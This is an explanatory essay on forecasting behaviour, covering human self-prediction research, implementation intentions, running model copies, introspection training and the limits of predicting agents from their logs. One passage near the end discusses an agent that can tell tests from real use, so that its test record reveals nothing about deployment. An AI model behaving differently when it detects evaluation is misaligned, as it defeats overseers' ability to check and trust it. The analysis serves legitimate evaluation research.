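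Small uncertainties also add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.98 probability of going as predicted, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of having no wrong predictions falls to about half by step 34. For a 90% chance of predicting all 50 steps correctly, the probability for each step would have to be about 0.998.

In real tasks the steps aren't independent. One unexpected step often leads to several more, so errors cluster in some runs, and more of the other runs go entirely as predicted. The result of a long task can also be much easier to predict than the steps, because many departures from the predicted sequence don't change the result. An agent may read two files in the opposite order and write the same report, just as the student may take a different bus and still vote.

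### Using one's own record

People can improve their predictions with little effort by consulting their own base rate, meaning how often they have done the same thing before. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, sorted the information that people said they used to predict their own behavior into five categories. They then compared the use of these categories with accuracy, through correlations and an experiment, and found that attending to base rates and personal dispositions was useful.

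People rarely consider their past projects unprompted. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for it and only 7% were about past projects. The students also tended to attribute their own past lateness to more temporary and specific causes than a friend's lateness. A student who attributes a missed deadline to a broken laptop, for example, sees little reason to expect her next essay to be late.

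In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer tutorial due in one or two weeks. Some first recalled how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments. Others did this, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

| | No prompt | Recalled their record | Recalled it and linked it to the task |
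|---|---|---|---|
| Average days predicted | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Average days taken | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Share who finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Average error in either direction, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Correlation with actual days | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Recalling the past made little difference. Linking it to the task removed the bias but didn't make the typical prediction any closer, because predictions that were too late partly replaced ones that were too early. With about 40 students per group, the higher correlation in the last column could easily be due to chance.

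The students were right not to copy their record exactly. They reported that they usually finished assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. If they had all predicted this for the tutorial, they would have been about two and a half days too pessimistic on average, a larger bias than the students who had no prompt showed. Their usual finishing time also correlated at only 0.19 with when they finished the tutorial. A record is most useful when the new case closely resembles the old ones, and a short tutorial may not have been much like their other assignments.

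A person with no relevant record of her own can take the outside view by using other people's records. In Epley and Dunning's class, 90% of students predicted that they would vote and 61% did. At least 29% of these yes-or-no predictions were therefore wrong, a mean squared error of at least 0.29. Giving every student a 67% chance of voting, the turnout that peers expected, would have given an error of about 0.24. The comparison is a little unfair to the students because they could only answer yes or no.

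Base rates also help people forecast events outside their control. The Monkey Cage's *Experimental Analysis* (2012) describes a randomised test in which 308 people forecast changes in several figures, including the Dow Jones share index. Some learned how often changes of various sizes had occurred in the previous year, and others learned how far off their last predictions had been. Both kinds of information significantly improved accuracy, by about 10 or 15 per cent. People may find it easier to treat the next case as an exception when they predict their own behaviour, which this test did not ask them to do.

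### Plans that make the prediction come true

People can also reduce the error by making themselves more likely to do what they predicted. An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a situation to an action, such as "If my last lecture on Tuesday has finished, I will walk to the polling station." Because the plan specifies the moment in advance, the person is less likely to forget to act or miss the moment.

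Gollwitzer and Brandstatter (1997) found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had made such plans. That comparison alone can't show that the plans helped, since more committed people may be more likely to plan. But when the researchers gave everyone the same difficult goal and told half of them to make a plan, planning had similar benefits.

Far more evidence supports these plans than the other remedies for people, although the estimated benefit has shrunk. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who act from 50% to about 74%. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when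 they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports an average effect on behaviour of 0.27, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 61%. Successful experiments are more likely to be published. One method of correcting for this barely changed the overall average effect of 0.36, while another cut it to 0.15.

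An effect of 0.27 would have raised turnout in Epley and Dunning's class from 61% to about 71%, still well below the 90% who said they would vote. Making a plan takes only a minute, but it helps only with things a person wants to do. A plan won't make a dieter's forecast that she will probably eat the cake more accurate, unless she plans to eat it. If planning also makes a person more confident, some of the gap between prediction and behaviour will return.

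### Stating a range or declining to predict

People can be more honest about their uncertainty without making their predictions more accurate. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites experiments by Lee Ross and his colleagues, with more than 10,000 judgments, in which people were roughly 10 to 15 per cent overconfident when predicting their own and others' behaviour. Lowering every stated probability by that much would be easy. But it would be too small a correction for the students who were 74% certain of finishing academic tasks on time and finished 37% of them on time, so the size of the correction has to depend on the behaviour.

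Imagined ranges have the same weakness as single forecasts. Only about 38% of the honours students finished their theses between their best-case and worst-case dates. The worst-case dates were less biased than the students' single best estimates, but the average error in either direction was about the same, at 23.2 days for the worst-case dates and 22.6 for the best estimates.

A better method is to take the range from past errors. Suppose a student's last ten essays took between 1.1 and 2.4 times as long as she predicted. If she now predicts five days for an essay, she can say it will probably take between five and a half and twelve days. The range is wide, but whoever marks the essay can plan around it.

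People can improve the average accuracy of their predictions by declining to make the ones that would be least accurate. If the five students who gave themselves a 60% chance of voting had declined to predict, the mean squared error would have fallen from 0.245 to 0.17. But the forecast would have covered only half the class and left out four of the five students who stayed at home, and a campaign may want to find those students in particular.

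### Running a copy

A developer can predict what a language model will do by sending the same request to a copy of it and watching the result. This accounts for anything about the model that its self-description leaves out, but a single run is a poor forecast of behaviour that varies. If the model deletes a file in 30% of runs, the copy and the original will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, while always predicting that the model won't delete the file would be wrong only 30% of the time.

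Running more copies solves this problem. If the developer runs n copies and uses the share that delete the file as the forecast, the expected squared error is 0.21 × (1 + 1/n). That is 0.231 with ten copies and about 0.212 with a hundred, close to the limit of 0.21. If the answer is a single word, the developer needs only one forward pass, which gives the probability of each possible word. Long answers have too many possible continuations to list, so the developer has to sample them.

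Rounding, like sampling, can make copies diverge. A computer rounds numbers as it calculates, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may process a request alone or together with other people's requests, and this can change the rounding even when the text and the weights are identical.

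Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, studied a case where tiny differences matter. In many recent models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding can determine which one the router ranks first. This may then change a close choice between two words, so that copies of the model continue different texts.

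Geiping trained models to report which expert the router had ranked highest. When two experts were nearly tied, the models usually named one of the two but could only guess which had ranked higher. So even after this training, their self-reports missed the detail on which the copies differed.

The copies' surroundings can also differ from those of the real task. A web search may return a different page an hour later, and a simulated customer won't write exactly what a real one would. For a long task, each copy also takes about as much computing as the task itself and needs a safe place to run. For example, a developer testing whether an agent will delete a company's records can't use the real records.

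### Reading internal activity and keeping a log

Researchers can also read a model's activations directly, or train the model to report some of them. Geiping trained his models by asking them about their processing of earlier words in the conversation, such as which expert a given layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models each layer had 256 experts, so a random guess would be right less than 0.4% of the time. The models learned to answer many such questions, including some about the probabilities they had given to the next word. They couldn't learn to report what share of the routing weight the top-ranked expert had received.

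Geiping's training also avoided the problem of outdated records that Blandfort and Pawar encountered. It changed the models' internal states too, but he took each correct answer from the same forward pass in which the model was learning it. When an internal state changed during training, the models mostly reported the new one. But these reports were about words the models had already processed, so they don't show that a model could use such knowledge to predict what it will do.

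An agent's harness can log every request, tool call and answer, so anyone can work out base rates without relying on memory. Logs work best for common behaviours. If an agent has never deleted a file in 100 comparable runs, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a deletion. The log also becomes a less reliable guide to the agent's behaviour whenever the developer changes the model, because the older entries describe a different agent.

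### What a record cannot settle

Even with an endless log of an agent's behaviour, an observer may not be able to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out exactly how much an observer can predict about an idealised agent from such a log. The agent always takes the action that is best according to its model of the world, and it is right about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. The observer can see the agent's actions and what happens, but not its model.

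In the main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. Among them, A works for half and B works for all. The developers now want to use the system for people taking a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level.

The record shows what happens at that level only for the 40% who would have been there anyway. Nobody has seen the other 60% at that level, so the system might believe that a treatment would work for all of them or for none.

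| Treatment | Lowest success rate the system could expect | Highest success rate it could expect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. B's expected advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that fit the record equally well. An agent with the first model expects 80% success from B and 20% from A, so it chooses B. An agent with the second expects 40% from B and 80% from A, so it chooses A.

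The observer could rule out A if the new condition had been more common. If 90% of patients had already been at that blood pressure, with the same results, the system's estimated success rate would be at least 90% for B and at most 55% for A, so it would certainly choose B. With these success rates, the observer can predict the choice from the record once more than two thirds of patients have the condition.

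If the system learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no record can rule out any choice. The observer's uncertainty also grows if the system is slightly wrong about familiar conditions, or pursues a goal that only roughly matches the one its developers measured. B's largest possible disadvantage rose from 40 points to 55 in one such calculation and to 64 in another. Records from several different environments can narrow the range.

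These bounds show only what the record guarantees, and they treat every model of the world that fits the record equally, however strange. A doctor might have good reason to think that B would work in the new patients too, and her forecast that the system will choose B might well be right. The bounds also don't apply to someone who can run a copy of the system on a patient who takes the second drug. An agent that can rehearse the new case using its own model of the world may also be able to predict a choice that its log doesn't determine.

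The same reasoning shows why it matters whether an agent can recognise a test. If the agent can tell tests from real use and its log contains only tests, the log rules out no behaviour in real use unless the observer assumes that the agent cares about the same things and expects the same results in both. Running a copy in another test wouldn't help if the copy recognised that test too. The developer would need tests that the agent can't distinguish from real use, or a log of real use.

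### Robots that refit a model of their own body

An accurate self-model can also become outdated when the agent changes. Some robots deal with this by repeatedly checking a model of their body against their sensor readings. A four-legged robot built by Bongard and colleagues (2006) worked out its own structure from how its sensor readings changed when it moved. After it lost part of a leg, it revised the model and found another way to walk. Geiping traces this work from the 2006 robot through later systems, including several from 2019 to 2024.

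The basic method is a loop:

1. The robot uses its self-model to calculate what its sensors should register after a movement.
2. It makes the movement and compares the readings with the calculation.
3. If they differ, it adjusts the model, for instance by shortening one leg in it, until the model fits the readings.
4. It plans its next movements with the revised model.

A robot can check each prediction within moments and repeat the test as often as needed. The student gets one result per election, and a language model normally gets none, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. The robot's sensors also measure the same thing its self-model describes, such as the angle of a joint. No single reading would show that a self-model was wrong about a tendency like giving in to an insistent user.

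But a model of the body predicts only what will happen if the robot sends a particular command to its motors, not which command the robot will choose. A robot could calculate exactly where its hand will be after any arm movement and still be unable to predict whether it will reach for a cup.
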